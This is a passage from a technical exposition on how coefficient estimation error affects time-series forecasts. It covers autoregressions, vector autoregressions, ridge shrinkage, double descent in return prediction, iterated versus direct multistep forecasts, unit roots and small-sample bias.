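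With a fixed order that is too small, the two kinds of forecast differ by the cross term described earlier, and Ing and Wei cite work by Kunitomo and Yamamoto in which the difference was substantial. As a simple example, suppose the series is $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, the shocks are normal with unit variance, and the forecaster fits one lag. The estimated coefficient varies around zero with variance $3/n$, and the series has variance 4/3, so estimation adds $4/n$ to the error on an independent copy. On the fitted series it adds only $1.33/n$. Products of neighbouring values are positively autocorrelated in this series, so if recent neighbours had the same sign, the next pair probably will too. A coefficient that is positive by chance therefore tends to have the right sign for predicting the next value of its own series, but not of an independent one.

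Ing and Wei also give an exception among correctly specified models. For a random walk with an estimated lag coefficient, the estimation error on the fitted series is only $2/13.2859$, or about 15%, of the error on an independent copy. When the fitted walk has moved far from zero, its latest value is probably large, which magnifies any error in the coefficient, but large values also make the estimate more precise. With an independent copy, the latest value may be large even when the estimate is imprecise.

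### Several series

A vector autoregression forecasts several series together by regressing each one on the recent values of all of them. With $m$ series, $p$ lags and an intercept, each equation has $mp+1$ coefficients, and the system has $m(mp+1)$. The argument for a single series applies to each equation, so estimation error increases the one-step mean squared forecast error by a proportion of about $(mp+1)/n$.

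With 200 observations and four lags, a model of a single series has five coefficients, and estimating them raises the one-step error 2.5% above its large-sample value. A model of seven series has 29 coefficients per equation, and estimating them raises the error by 14.5%. The other six series must therefore lower the large-sample one-step error by more than about 10.5% to improve the forecast. The online textbook chapter *Vector autoregressions* warns that unrelated variables make forecasts less accurate by raising the estimation error.

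Lewis and Reinsel (1985), in *Prediction of multivariate time series by autoregressive model fitting*, derived the factor $1+mp/n$ for series with an infinite autoregression, letting the order grow with the sample. Their factor has no term for an intercept and gives 14% for the seven series. Grigoryeva and Ortega refer readers to Lütkepohl (2005), in *New Introduction to Multiple Time Series Analysis*, for the detailed formulas. At one step, with an intercept, the textbook formula for the covariance matrix of the forecast errors is

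$$\Big(1+\frac{mp+1}{n}\Big)\,\Sigma ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the innovations.

Grigoryeva and Ortega expect estimation to be the main source of error in many multivariate problems, although it is usually small for one series. At one step, estimation error is the main source only if the model is very large. It matches the noise when each equation has about half as many coefficients as there are observations. The linear rule puts this threshold at one coefficient per observation, but the rule fails well before the model is that large.

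### When the number of coefficients approaches the sample size

The rule replaces $\sum x_tx_t^\top$ with its average, which is safe only if $n$ is much larger than the number of coefficients $k$. For independent observations with normally distributed regressors, the exact estimation error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k}{n-k-1}.$$

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) credits this result to Breiman and Freedman. The denominator comes from the variance of each estimated coefficient. Each estimate uses only the part of its regressor that the other $k-1$ regressors cannot reproduce in the sample. For independent regressors with unit variance, the sum of squares of that part has a chi-squared distribution with $n-k+1$ degrees of freedom. The variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2$ divided by this sum, and the average of the sum's reciprocal is $1/(n-k-1)$. Adding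 the $k$ variances gives the formula. Correlation between the regressors does not change the result, because least squares gives the same forecasts after any invertible linear change of regressors.

With 100 observations, the two formulas give these estimation errors as multiples of the noise:

| Coefficients | Linear rule, $k/n$ | Exact, $k/(n-k-1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
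| 50 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 75 | 0.75 | 3.13 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 10.00 |

The expected error is infinite at 99 and 100 coefficients. Near that point, some combination of the regressors hardly varies in the sample, so its coefficient is estimated very imprecisely, but the combination varies as much as usual in new data. If the model omits relevant regressors, the same factor multiplies both the noise variance and the variance of the omitted regressors' contribution.

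Lagged inputs satisfy these assumptions only approximately. Each value of the series is the outcome in one row and an input in up to $p$ others, so the rows are not independent. The regression also has $p$ fewer rows than the series has observations, because the first $p$ values lack a full set of lags. Fifty lags on a series of 100 observations leave 50 rows for 50 coefficients, so the model fits the sample exactly. A seven-variable system with 24 monthly lags and 200 months of data has 169 coefficients in each equation and only 176 rows. By the formula, its estimation error would be about 28 times the noise.

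Broersen (2000), in *Finite Sample Criteria for Autoregressive Order Selection*, uses finite-sample formulas when the maximum order exceeds a tenth of the number of observations. These formulas are empirical approximations and depend on the method used to estimate the coefficients.

### Shrinkage

A forecaster can keep many coefficients and still reduce the estimation error by pulling the estimates towards zero or some other preset value. This lowers their variance but adds bias. Ridge regression does it by adding a penalty to the sum of squares and choosing the coefficients $b$ that minimise

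$$\sum\big(y_{t+1}-b^\top x_t\big)^2+\lambda\sum_j b_j^2 .$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, ridge multiplies every least-squares estimate by roughly $s=n/(n+\lambda)$. A coefficient with true value $\beta_j$ then contributes

$$s^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+(1-s)^2\beta_j^2$$

to the forecast error, compared with $\sigma^2/n$ for least squares. With 100 observations, unit innovation variance and a true coefficient of 0.1, the best multiplier is 0.5, and it halves the contribution from 0.010 to 0.005. The same multiplier applied to a coefficient of 0.3 raises the contribution to 0.025. Shrinkage therefore works best when most coefficients are small relative to their sampling error, as coefficients on distant lags and on other series often are.

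With a fixed $\lambda$, the multiplier tends to one as the sample grows, so the added bias is part of the estimation error. If $\lambda$ grows in proportion to $n$, the coefficients remain too small even in the limit, and the resulting loss counts as approximation error.

When the inputs are correlated, ridge regression shrinks the coefficients most in the directions where the inputs vary least. In a direction with variance $d_j^2$, it multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $d_j^2/(d_j^2+z)$, where $z=\lambda/n$. In *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure complexity by the effective degrees of freedom, which is the sum of these multipliers plus one for the intercept. By this measure, a model with 1,000 predictors and a very large penalty has a dimension of about 1, while an unpenalised model with 15 predictors has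 a dimension of 16. The variance part of the estimation error depends on the squares of the multipliers, which are no larger than the multipliers themselves, so it is at most $\sigma^2/n$ times the effective degrees of freedom.

Bayesian vector autoregressions shrink coefficient estimates by using a prior, a probability distribution assigned to the coefficients before the forecaster sees the data. If the prior is normal, centred on zero, and has the same variance for every coefficient, the posterior mean is the ridge estimate. A common alternative prior for economic data centres each series on a random walk and pulls the coefficients on distant lags and other series more strongly towards zero.

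The forecaster still has to choose how strongly to shrink. Earlier researchers often based this choice on the marginal data density, the probability density of the observed data averaged over the prior. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025) instead derives criteria from estimates of the forecast error to choose the strength of shrinkage, the number of lags and the type of estimator together.

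### More coefficients than observations

When $k$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the sample exactly. The usual choice is the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is also the limit of ridge regression as the penalty goes to zero. The data determine the coefficients in only $n$ directions, and this "ridgeless" estimator sets the rest to zero. For independent normal regressors with unit variance, Belkin and colleagues give its mean squared error as

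$$B\Big(1-\frac nk\Big)+(C+\sigma^2)\Big(1+\frac{n}{k-n-1}\Big),$$

where $B$ is the sum of squared true coefficients on the included regressors and $C$ is the sum for the omitted ones. The term $B(1-n/k)$ is the signal lost in the directions set to zero. The factor $1+n/(k-n-1)$ falls as $k$ grows, because the estimator spreads the shocks it has fitted over more and more coefficients. The error therefore peaks near $k=n$ and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

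Belkin and colleagues illustrate the pattern with 40 observations and 100 equally plausible regressors, with a total signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Forecasting zero has an error of 1.04. Their formula gives an error of about 26 for a random choice of 38 regressors and 0.67 for all 100, which is lower than for any number up to 40. Using all 100 works here because the signal variance is 25 times the noise variance. Laguerre (2026) writes in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that models of financial returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variance. If the signal variance is 0.05 and the noise variance is 0.95, using all 100 regressors has an error of 1.62, compared with 1 for forecasting zero.

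If the forecaster can add the most useful regressors first, the second descent also loses its advantage, and the lowest error occurs with no more than $n$ regressors. Lags often come close to this ordering because recent values usually matter most, so there is less reason to expect a gain from thousands of lags than from thousands of interchangeable predictors. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026) finds that dependence between observations can produce several peaks in the error curve.

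In *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026) find double descent for US inflation, personal income, industrial production and unemployment when they add predictors to a first-order autoregression until the coefficients outnumber the observations. In theory, fitting the data exactly does little harm if a few strong common factors carry the signal and a great many weak components of similar variance absorb the noise. Macroeconomic datasets have the strong factors, but their 100 to 200 series provide too few weak components, so they add synthetic copies of the data, simulated from an estimated factor model. With many copies, the method becomes a form of ridge regression that compares periods by their factor values. The method beat a standard factor model for 92% to 99% of monthly series, depending on the horizon. They attribute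 the gain to this implicit regularisation rather than to the number of coefficients.

### The dispute over stock returns

The strongest claims for very large models concern the US stock market. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. Its best-known application turns 15 predictors into 12,000 random Fourier features (sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the predictors) and fits them to only 12 months of returns. A strategy that bought more of the market when the forecast was higher performed well out of sample.

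Nagel (2025) shows in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that when such a model has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in the sample, with more weight on months whose predictors are more similar to the current ones. Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar months are the most recent. The weights are also larger when the predictors have been stable. The result is close to a momentum strategy, which bets that recent returns will continue, but with smaller bets in volatile periods.

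Nagel then added an artificial component to returns so that they tended to reverse. The strategy still bet on momentum and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the predictive content from the predictors but kept their persistence and volatility, and the strategy performed almost as well as before. These experiments are stronger evidence than a good or bad historical record because the forecasts hardly changed when Nagel changed what there was to learn from the data.

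Guo and colleagues compare the same kind of model with the average return over the previous 12 months. From 1931 to 2020, the ridgeless model's mean squared error was about 1% higher than the average's, and the model was still less accurate when cross-validation chose the penalty. In 48% of months, cross-validation picked the largest penalty available, which reduces the forecast to the average. They do find double descent, but their explanation doesn't require the predictors to carry any signal. If no predictor matters and the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, the ridgeless model's estimation error is $\sigma^2/(k/n-1)$. With 1,000 features per observation, this is 0.1% of the noise variance, because the estimated slopes are close to zero.

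Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and stress the limits on what any method can learn from a small sample. That last point also weakens the conclusion of Guo and colleagues that standard predictors have no forecasting power, because estimation error could hide a weak but real signal. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) addresses this problem by estimating a lower bound on the true predictability of a series, using ridge regressions with up to 20,000 random features. But Nagel's account explains why a strategy fitted to 12 months of data succeeds, whereas a signal that the model cannot learn from that much data does not.

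Laguerre's results support large models under some conditions. He compares ridge regression on random features with a forecast of zero and finds a minimum penalty below which ridge forecasts worse, however strong the signal is. Above that minimum, ridge needs a larger penalty to outperform the zero forecast when the signal is weaker. If the relation between predictors and returns changes after fitting, the signal has to be even stronger. Portfolios that he built with a penalty chosen this way outperformed a simple strategy of betting on short-term reversals. The larger penalty also lowers the effective degrees of freedom, so a model with thousands of features can behave like a much smaller one.

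## How estimation error changes with the horizon

A correctly specified model has no approximation error, so all of its forecast error beyond the noise is estimation error. At one step, estimating $p$ coefficients adds about $p\sigma^2/n$ to the mean squared forecast error, whatever the coefficients' values. At longer horizons, the increase also depends on those values and on whether the forecaster iterates a one-step model or fits a model directly for each horizon.

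### How iterating carries a coefficient error forward

Suppose the series is a first-order autoregression with coefficient $\phi$ and a known mean. The iterated forecast is $\hat\phi^h y_t$, and the best possible forecast is $\phi^h y_t$. The derivative of $\phi^h$ is $h\phi^{h-1}$, so a small error in $\hat\phi$ changes the $h$-step weight by about $h\phi^{h-1}$ times as much. The estimate has variance $(1-\phi^2)/n$ and the input has variance $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, which gives an estimation error of

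$$\big(h\phi^{h-1}\big)^2\cdot\frac{1-\phi^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}=h^2\phi^{2(h-1)}\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The factor $h$ appears because the forecaster uses the same wrong coefficient $h$ times. The factor $\phi^{h-1}$ appears because the other $h-1$ multiplications shrink each error. Statisticians call this use of a derivative the delta method, and Grigoryeva and Ortega describe it as standard in earlier work on forecasts from estimated models.

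With several lags, a matrix $L_h$ takes the place of the derivative. If $\hat\beta-\beta$ is the error in the one-step coefficients, the error in the $h$-step weights is approximately $L_h(\hat\beta-\beta)$, where

$$L_h=\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j A^{h-1-j}.$$

The $\psi_j$ are the moving-average weights from the noise formula. The $p\times p$ matrix $A$ has the coefficients $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_p$ in its first column, ones just above the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each term of the sum follows the error from one use of the model. When $j$ steps remain, some of the model's inputs are themselves forecasts, and $A^{h-1-j}$ expresses them in terms of the original data. The error made at that step then affects the final forecast with weight $\psi_j$, as a shock at that date would. For two lags and two steps, the weights are $\phi_1^2+\phi_2$ and $\phi_1\phi_2$, and $L_2$ is their matrix of derivatives:

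$$L_2=\begin{pmatrix}2\phi_1 & 1\\ \phi_2 & \phi_1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The one-step coefficients have covariance matrix $\sigma^2\Gamma^{-1}/n$, where $\Gamma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The estimation error of the iterated forecast is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma L_h\Gamma^{-1}L_h^\top\big).$$

At one step, $L_1$ is the identity matrix and the trace is $p$, as before. At longer horizons, $\Gamma$ no longer cancels, so the trace depends on the persistence of the series.

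Bhansali (1974), in *Asymptotic Mean-Square Error of Predicting More than One-Step Ahead*, gave an early expression for this error when the coefficients are estimated from the Yule-Walker equations, which match the model's autocorrelations to those of the sample. Chan, Huang and Ing (2013), in *Moment Bounds and Mean Squared Prediction Errors of Long-Memory Time Series*, credit Yamamoto with a 1981 version for ARMA models, but call its derivation somewhat heuristic. Ing (2003), in *Multistep Prediction in Autoregressive Processes*, proved the least-squares result for forecasts of the same series used to fit the model. The proof requires the shocks to have a finite moment of some order greater than both 8 and $2(h+1)$, because the forecast contains high powers of the estimates. At ten steps, that order must exceed 22. Normal shocks meet the requirement at every horizon.

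### Why direct regressions have overlapping errors

A direct regression of $y_{t+h}$ on the inputs $x_t$ leaves the error

$$u_t=\psi_0\varepsilon_{t+h}+\psi_1\varepsilon_{t+h-1}+\dots+\psi_{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Each shock appears in the errors of $h$ neighbouring periods, so these errors are correlated. To find how much this matters, collect the terms of $\sum x_tu_t$ by shock. Apart from a few terms at the ends of the sample,

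$$\sum_t x_tu_t=\sum_s\varepsilon_s\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j\,x_{s-h+j}\Big).$$

Every input in the bracket comes before $\varepsilon_s$, so the terms for different shocks are uncorrelated. Let $C_h$ be the covariance matrix of the bracketed sum. The same steps as at one step then give Ing's second expression, the estimation error of the direct forecast:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Gamma^{-1}C_h\big).$$

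For a first-order autoregression, the covariance of the $i$-th and $j$-th terms in the bracket, divided by the variance of the series, is $\phi^{i+j}\phi^{|i-j|}$. This equals $\phi^{2m}$, where $m$ is the larger of $i$ and $j$. There are $2m+1$ such pairs for each $m$, so the direct estimation error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{h-1}(2m+1)\,\phi^{2m}.$$

### The two methods in a first-order autoregression

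With $\phi=0.9$ the two formulas give the values below. The last two columns compare them with the noise for a sample of 100 observations.

| Horizon | Iterated error, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Direct error, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Iterated, share of noise | Direct, share of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 3.1% | 4.2% |
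| 10 | 15.0 | 31.2 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 20 | 7.3 | 46.3 | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| 40 | 0.4 | 50.0 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The iterated error peaks at nine and ten steps. At shorter horizons, each additional use of the estimated coefficient adds more error than the shrinkage removes. At longer horizons the shrinkage is the larger effect, because the true weight $0.9^h$ and the estimated weight $\hat\phi^h$ both approach zero as long as the estimate is below one. The one-step fit is therefore enough to show that the latest observation is of little use for predicting the distant future.

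A direct regression has to learn this again at every horizon. At forty steps the true slope is only 0.015, but the fitted slope still varies from sample to sample, and the forecaster multiplies it by the latest value. Because both the input and the regression error are persistent, the products that determine the slope are correlated over time. This makes the slope's variance $(1+\phi^2)/(1-\phi^2)\approx9.5$ times what it would be with $n$ independent observations. Multiplying this factor by the variance of the input, 5.26, gives the limit of about 50.

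The estimation error of the iterated forecast peaks earlier for a less persistent series. With $\phi=0.5$ it is the same at one step and two, and then falls. With a smaller coefficient it falls from the start, occasionally by more than the noise rises. Grigoryeva and Ortega point out that the total error may then decrease with the horizon. For example, if $\phi=0.05$ and $n=100$, the total error is about 1.010 times the innovation variance at one step and 1.003 times at two.

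The delta method is less accurate at long horizons because $\phi^h$ is strongly curved there. With $\phi=0.9$ and 100 observations, the standard deviation of $\hat\phi$ is about 0.044. The true twenty-step weight is 0.12, but an estimate of $\phi$ one standard deviation too high gives 0.32, and one standard deviation too low gives 0.045. The linear approximation gives 0.24 and 0.004. The table is therefore more reliable for the overall pattern than for the exact error at twenty or forty steps.

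Estimating the mean of the series changes the long-horizon result more. It adds the same amount to both methods,

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(\psi_0+\psi_1+\dots+\psi_{h-1}\big)^2 .$$

Estimating the mean adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared error at one step, as estimating any other coefficient does. With $\phi=0.9$, it adds $42\sigma^2/n$ at ten steps and approaches $100\sigma^2/n$ at long horizons, because the average of a persistent series is a poor estimate of its mean. The estimation error of the iterated forecast then approaches $100\sigma^2/n$, rather than zero as it does when the mean is known, and that of the direct forecast approaches $150\sigma^2/n$. With 100 observations, these limits are 19% and 29% of the long-horizon noise variance. The iterated forecast is still more accurate, but at ten steps the direct forecast's estimation error is only 28% larger, compared with 108%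 when the mean is known.

### Model dimension and horizon together

At two steps Ing's expressions simplify for any order. If the model has at least as many lags as the true process, the estimation errors are

$$\text{iterated: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[(p+2)\phi_1^2+p-1+\phi_p^2\big],$$

$$\text{direct: }\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[(p+2)\phi_1^2+p\big].$$

The direct expression equals $p/n$ times the two-step noise variance, $\sigma^2(1+\phi_1^2)$, plus $2\phi_1^2\sigma^2/n$ for the overlap between neighbouring errors. Each coefficient adds $1/n$ of the noise variance, which grows with the horizon, so the effects of dimension and horizon multiply.

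Iterating reduces the two-step estimation error by $(1-\phi_p^2)\sigma^2/n$, however many lags the model has. This is most of the direct forecast's estimation error in a model with one lag and a small coefficient, but only a small part of it in a model with many lags. For example, fitting ten lags to a first-order series with coefficient 0.9 gives two-step estimation errors of $18.7\sigma^2/n$ for the iterated forecast and $19.7\sigma^2/n$ for the direct one.

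At longer horizons, unnecessary lags do more harm to direct forecasts. Each lag beyond the true order adds exactly $1/n$ of the noise at that horizon to the direct error. Fitting two lags to the same first-order series thus adds 4.6 (in units of $\sigma^2/n$) at ten steps and 5.2 at twenty. The iterated error becomes

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\phi^{2(h-2)}\big[(h-1)^2+2h\phi^2\big],$$

which is higher than the one-lag error by 3.0 at ten steps and 1.6 at twenty. The extra coefficient's error eventually fades from the iterated forecast, as the error in the first coefficient does.

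Bhansali (1997) showed in *Direct Autoregressive Predictors for Multistep Prediction* that if the iterated and direct methods use the same number of lags, and that number is at least the true order, the iterated forecast has the smaller large-sample estimation error at every horizon beyond one. Somalwar and colleagues reach the same ranking for correctly specified linear systems. The iterated forecast has less estimation error because its one-step regression has independent errors and uses all the data to estimate one set of coefficients, which then determines the weights at every horizon. The direct method fits a separate regression for each horizon and ignores how the weights are related.

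The gap between the methods never narrows as the horizon grows. *Selecting optimal multistep predictors for autoregressive processes of unknown order* uses a recursion from Ing's earlier work, in which the gap at $h+1$ steps equals the gap at $h$ steps plus $\sigma^2$ times the variance of the iterated $h$-step weight on the latest value. Ing also used this recursion to correct Bhansali's formula for two-lag models at three steps, which gave half the true gap. For a first-order series fitted with two lags, the correct three-step gap is $2\sigma^2/n$.

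### When the direct forecast needs fewer lags

Bhansali's ranking compares models of equal order, but a direct forecast may need fewer lags than the one-step model. In the series $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, the best two-step forecast is $0.5\,y_t$. A direct regression with one lag is correctly specified and has estimation error $\sigma^2/n$. The one-step model needs two lags, and its iterated forecast has estimation error $1.25\sigma^2/n$.

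The additional $0.25\sigma^2/n$ arises because the iterated forecast puts a weight of $\hat\phi_1\hat\phi_2$ on $y_{t-1}$. This weight should be zero because $\phi_1$ is zero, but the estimate of $\phi_1$ is not. The direct forecast avoids this error because it omits $y_{t-1}$. Its advantage thus comes from a correct restriction, not from fitting the two-step error. A forecaster who knew that $\phi_1=0$ could also drop the first lag from the one-step model, and the iterated forecast would then be identical to the direct one, apart from effects at the ends of the sample.

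Ing shows that at two steps the shorter direct model always wins when it is sufficient. At three steps the result depends on the coefficients. When $\phi_2=-\phi_1^2$, the best three-step forecast of a second-order autoregression is $-\phi_1^3\,y_t$, so one lag is enough for the direct method while the iterated method needs two. Ing compared the methods on four such series, with 20,000 simulated samples at each of four sample sizes:

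| $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Direct error, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Iterated error, times $n/\sigma^2$ | Limiting ratio | Simulated ratio, $n=150$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.81 | 2.71 | 4.05 | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| 0.8 | −0.64 | 2.42 | 2.79 | 0.868 | 0.891 |
| 0.6 | −0.36 | 1.89 | 1.37 | 1.382 | 1.398 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.65 | 0.94 | 1.76 | 1.719 |

The ranking of the two forecasts changes at $\phi_2\approx-0.55$. Smaller coefficients reduce the estimation error of the iterated forecast more, because its three-step weights are products of the estimates and an error in one estimate is multiplied by the others. The estimation error of the direct forecast cannot fall below $\sigma^2/n$ in these series, because its regression always estimates one slope.

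The simulated ratios were close to their limits even with 150 observations, but they make the choice of method look more important than it is in practice. In the series with the largest coefficients, the direct method reduces the mean squared error by about 0.009 at that sample size, compared with noise of 1.81. Since the better method depends on unknown coefficients, Ing proposed using past forecast errors to select the order and the method together.

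### Unit roots

In a stationary series, shrinkage eventually overcomes the factor $h^2$ in the iterated error. A random walk has a coefficient of one, so nothing shrinks. Ing and colleagues prove that if the forecaster estimates that coefficient by least squares and then forecasts the same series, the estimation error is approximately

$$\frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{n}$$

for both methods. The noise grows only like $h\sigma^2$, so estimation error is a growing share of the total. With 100 observations it is 2% of the noise at one step and 20% at ten.

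If the changes in the series are also predictable, the error has two parts. Both methods share the term

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(b_0+b_1+\dots+b_{h-1}\big)^2,$$

where $b_j$ is again the sum of the moving-average weights of the changes up to lag $j$. The other part comes from forecasting the changes and depends on the method. When the changes follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and the forecaster fits two lags to the level, the values in units of $\sigma^2/n$ are:

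| Horizon | Shared part | Added by iterating | Added by direct fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 4.0 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 648 | 16 | 88 |

At ten steps the direct forecast's estimation error is only 11% larger than the iterated forecast's, because nearly all of both comes from the shared part. If the series has a unit root, imposing it and fitting one lag to the changes removes the shared part and reduces the estimation error at ten steps from 664 to 16. Forecasters have to weigh this possible gain against the approximation error from imposing a unit root that the series does not have.

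Bhansali's ranking and its exception both still hold with a unit root. Ing and colleagues examine a family of fourth-order models in which a direct three-step forecast needs only three lags. The shorter direct model was more efficient at three of the nine parameter values they tried and less efficient at the other six.

Estimation error increases with the number of unit roots, even at one step. According to Chan and colleagues, a model with $p$ lags and $v$ unit roots, fitted by least squares, has a one-step estimation error of $(p+v^2)\sigma^2/n$. They simulated three-lag models with 1,000 observations and obtained errors of 3.2, 4.2 and 6.8 times $\sigma^2/n$ for zero, one and two unit roots, compared with theoretical values of 3, 4 and 7.

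The alternative model estimates how many times to difference the series, allowing fractions. A random walk requires differencing once. For a random walk, the model's one-step estimation error is $\sigma^2/n$, half that of least squares. At ten steps it is less than $52\sigma^2/n$, compared with $200\sigma^2/n$ for least squares. The least-squares coefficient converges to its true value much faster than the estimated degree of differencing does, but it gives worse forecasts because even a tiny error in the coefficient is multiplied by the level of the series, which can be far from zero.

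For a series that needs only fractional differencing of degree $d$, Chan and colleagues find that the estimation error scales as $h^{2d-1}$ with the horizon $h$. It therefore grows roughly in proportion to $h$ for a random walk. For a stationary long-memory series, it shrinks very slowly, at the same rate as the predictable variance.

### How bias in the coefficients compounds

The large-sample expressions leave out the bias of the estimates, which can be a large part of the error in short samples. When the mean is estimated, the bias is approximately $-(1+3\phi)/n$, as given earlier, so the expected estimate is about 0.863 if $\phi=0.9$ and $n=100$. The one-step multiplier is then 4% too small. At ten steps, the true multiplier is $0.9^{10}=0.349$, while $0.863^{10}=0.229$, which is 34% too small. The forecasts therefore return to the mean too quickly.

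The average multiplier $\hat\phi^{10}$ is about 0.25, higher than 0.229, because estimates above the average raise the tenth power by more than equally distant estimates below the average lower it. The remaining shortfall of 0.10 adds about $5.26\times0.10^2\approx0.05$ to the mean squared error, a third of the 0.15 that the large-sample formula gives for the coefficient's variance.

When the mean is known, the least-squares bias is only about $-2\phi/n$, but *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Improved Prediction Intervals* (2009) emphasises that the bias depends strongly on the choice of estimator. With one lag, the Yule-Walker estimator differs from least squares only in having one more squared observation in the denominator, but this increases the bias by half, to about $-3\phi/n$. In simulations of second-order processes with 15 and 30 observations, *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1)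 and AR(2) processes* found that Yule-Walker was the most biased of three common methods.

Direct regressions do not raise a biased coefficient to a power, so they might seem to avoid the problem. In fact their slopes can be more biased. For a first-order autoregression with an estimated mean, an expansion of the kind Kendall used in 1954 gives the bias of the direct slope as approximately

$$-\frac1n\left[\frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}\big(1-\phi^h\big)+2h\phi^h\right].$$

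The bias in the estimated slope is $-(1+3\phi)/n$ at one step. At ten steps, with $\phi=0.9$ and 100 observations, it is −0.19, so the expected slope is about 0.16, although the true one is 0.35. At twenty steps the expected slope is about −0.09, although the true one is 0.12. Most of this bias comes from subtracting the sample mean. If a persistent series spends one part of the sample above that mean, it must spend another part below it, which makes distant values look negatively related.

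Herbst and Johannsen (2021), in *Bias in Local Projections*, find the same problem in macroeconomics. Local projections are direct regressions that estimate how a variable responds to a shock at each horizon. The bias at one horizon is a weighted sum of the true responses at other horizons, so if all the responses have the same sign, the bias pulls every estimate towards zero. For a first-order autoregressive series with coefficient 0.95, 100 observations and an observed shock as the only regressor, their formula gives an expected estimate of about 0.42 for the ten-period response, compared with a true value of 0.60. Adding the previous value of the series as a control removes much of the bias at short horizons but little of it at ten periods. The median sample in 71 studies that used the method was similar in length to this example, at about 95 time periods.

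In *Do Local Projections Solve the Bias Problem in Impulse Response Inference?*, Kilian and Kim found that local projections tended to have higher bias and higher variance in small samples than responses calculated by iterating a vector autoregression.

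## Iterated or direct forecasts when the model may be wrong

A direct forecast never has more approximation error than an iterated forecast from the same lags, but it has more estimation error if the model is correct. Only the estimation error shrinks as the sample grows, so the better method can depend on how much data the forecaster has.

### The sample size at which direct fitting wins

At a given horizon, let $a_I$ and $a_D$ be the approximation errors of the iterated and direct forecasts, and let $v_I/n$ and $v_D/n$ be their estimation errors. The noise is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The direct forecast is more accurate if

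$$a_D+\frac{v_D}{n}<a_I+\frac{v_I}{n},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n>\frac{v_D-v_I}{a_I-a_D}.$$

The numerator is the extra estimation error from direct fitting, multiplied by $n$, and the denominator is the reduction in approximation error. If the one-step model is correct, there is no reduction, so no sample is large enough for direct fitting to forecast more accurately.

Suppose the series $y_t=0.5\,y_{t-2}+\varepsilon_t$, with unit innovation variance, is forecast two steps ahead from one lag. The direct forecast has no approximation error and an estimation error of $1/n$. The iterated forecast has an approximation error of 1/3 and an estimation error of about $-4/n$. The direct forecast therefore has the smaller total error above a threshold of $(1+4)/(1/3)=15$ observations, which almost any realistic sample exceeds.

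The threshold is less favourable in the example of a signal observed with measurement error. With one lag and a known mean, both estimation errors follow from the large-sample variances of the sample autocorrelations, which a standard result called Bartlett's formula supplies. For forecasts of an independent copy of the series, the values are:

| Horizon | Saving in approximation error | Direct estimation error, times $n$ | Iterated estimation error, times $n$ | Threshold |
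|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.041 | 2.27 | 1.86 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 2.43 | 0.17 | 30 |
| 5 | 0.077 | 2.67 | −0.64 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 2.97 | −0.05 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 3.11 | 0.00 | 840 |

The formulas are rough for samples as small as the first threshold, but the direction is clear. The iterated model is badly wrong at twenty steps, yet direct fitting needs 840 observations to beat it. At that horizon the iterated forecast is practically the mean, which adds little error because little is predictable, while the direct regression still has to estimate a slope whose true value is only 0.06.

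Direct fitting also needs more observations to outperform iterating when the misspecification is mild. In a series close to a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9, direct fitting at ten steps has about $16.2\sigma^2/n$ more estimation error than iterating. It therefore needs about 350 observations to forecast better if iterating adds an approximation error equal to 1% of the ten-step noise, and about 3,500 if iterating adds 0.1%.

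Adding lags usually favours iterating. A longer one-step model comes closer to the best forecast, so direct fitting has less approximation error to remove, and any unnecessary lags increase the extra estimation error from direct fitting.

### One-step, multi-step and direct fitting in a linear system

Somalwar and colleagues compare the two methods, and a third that lies between them, in a system whose state $x_t$ is a vector that evolves linearly:

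$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+\text{shock}.$$

The inputs $u_t$ are known to the forecaster, as a machine's control commands would be. All three predictors use only the latest observation and the inputs, and their accuracy is measured by the squared error summed over the next $H$ steps.

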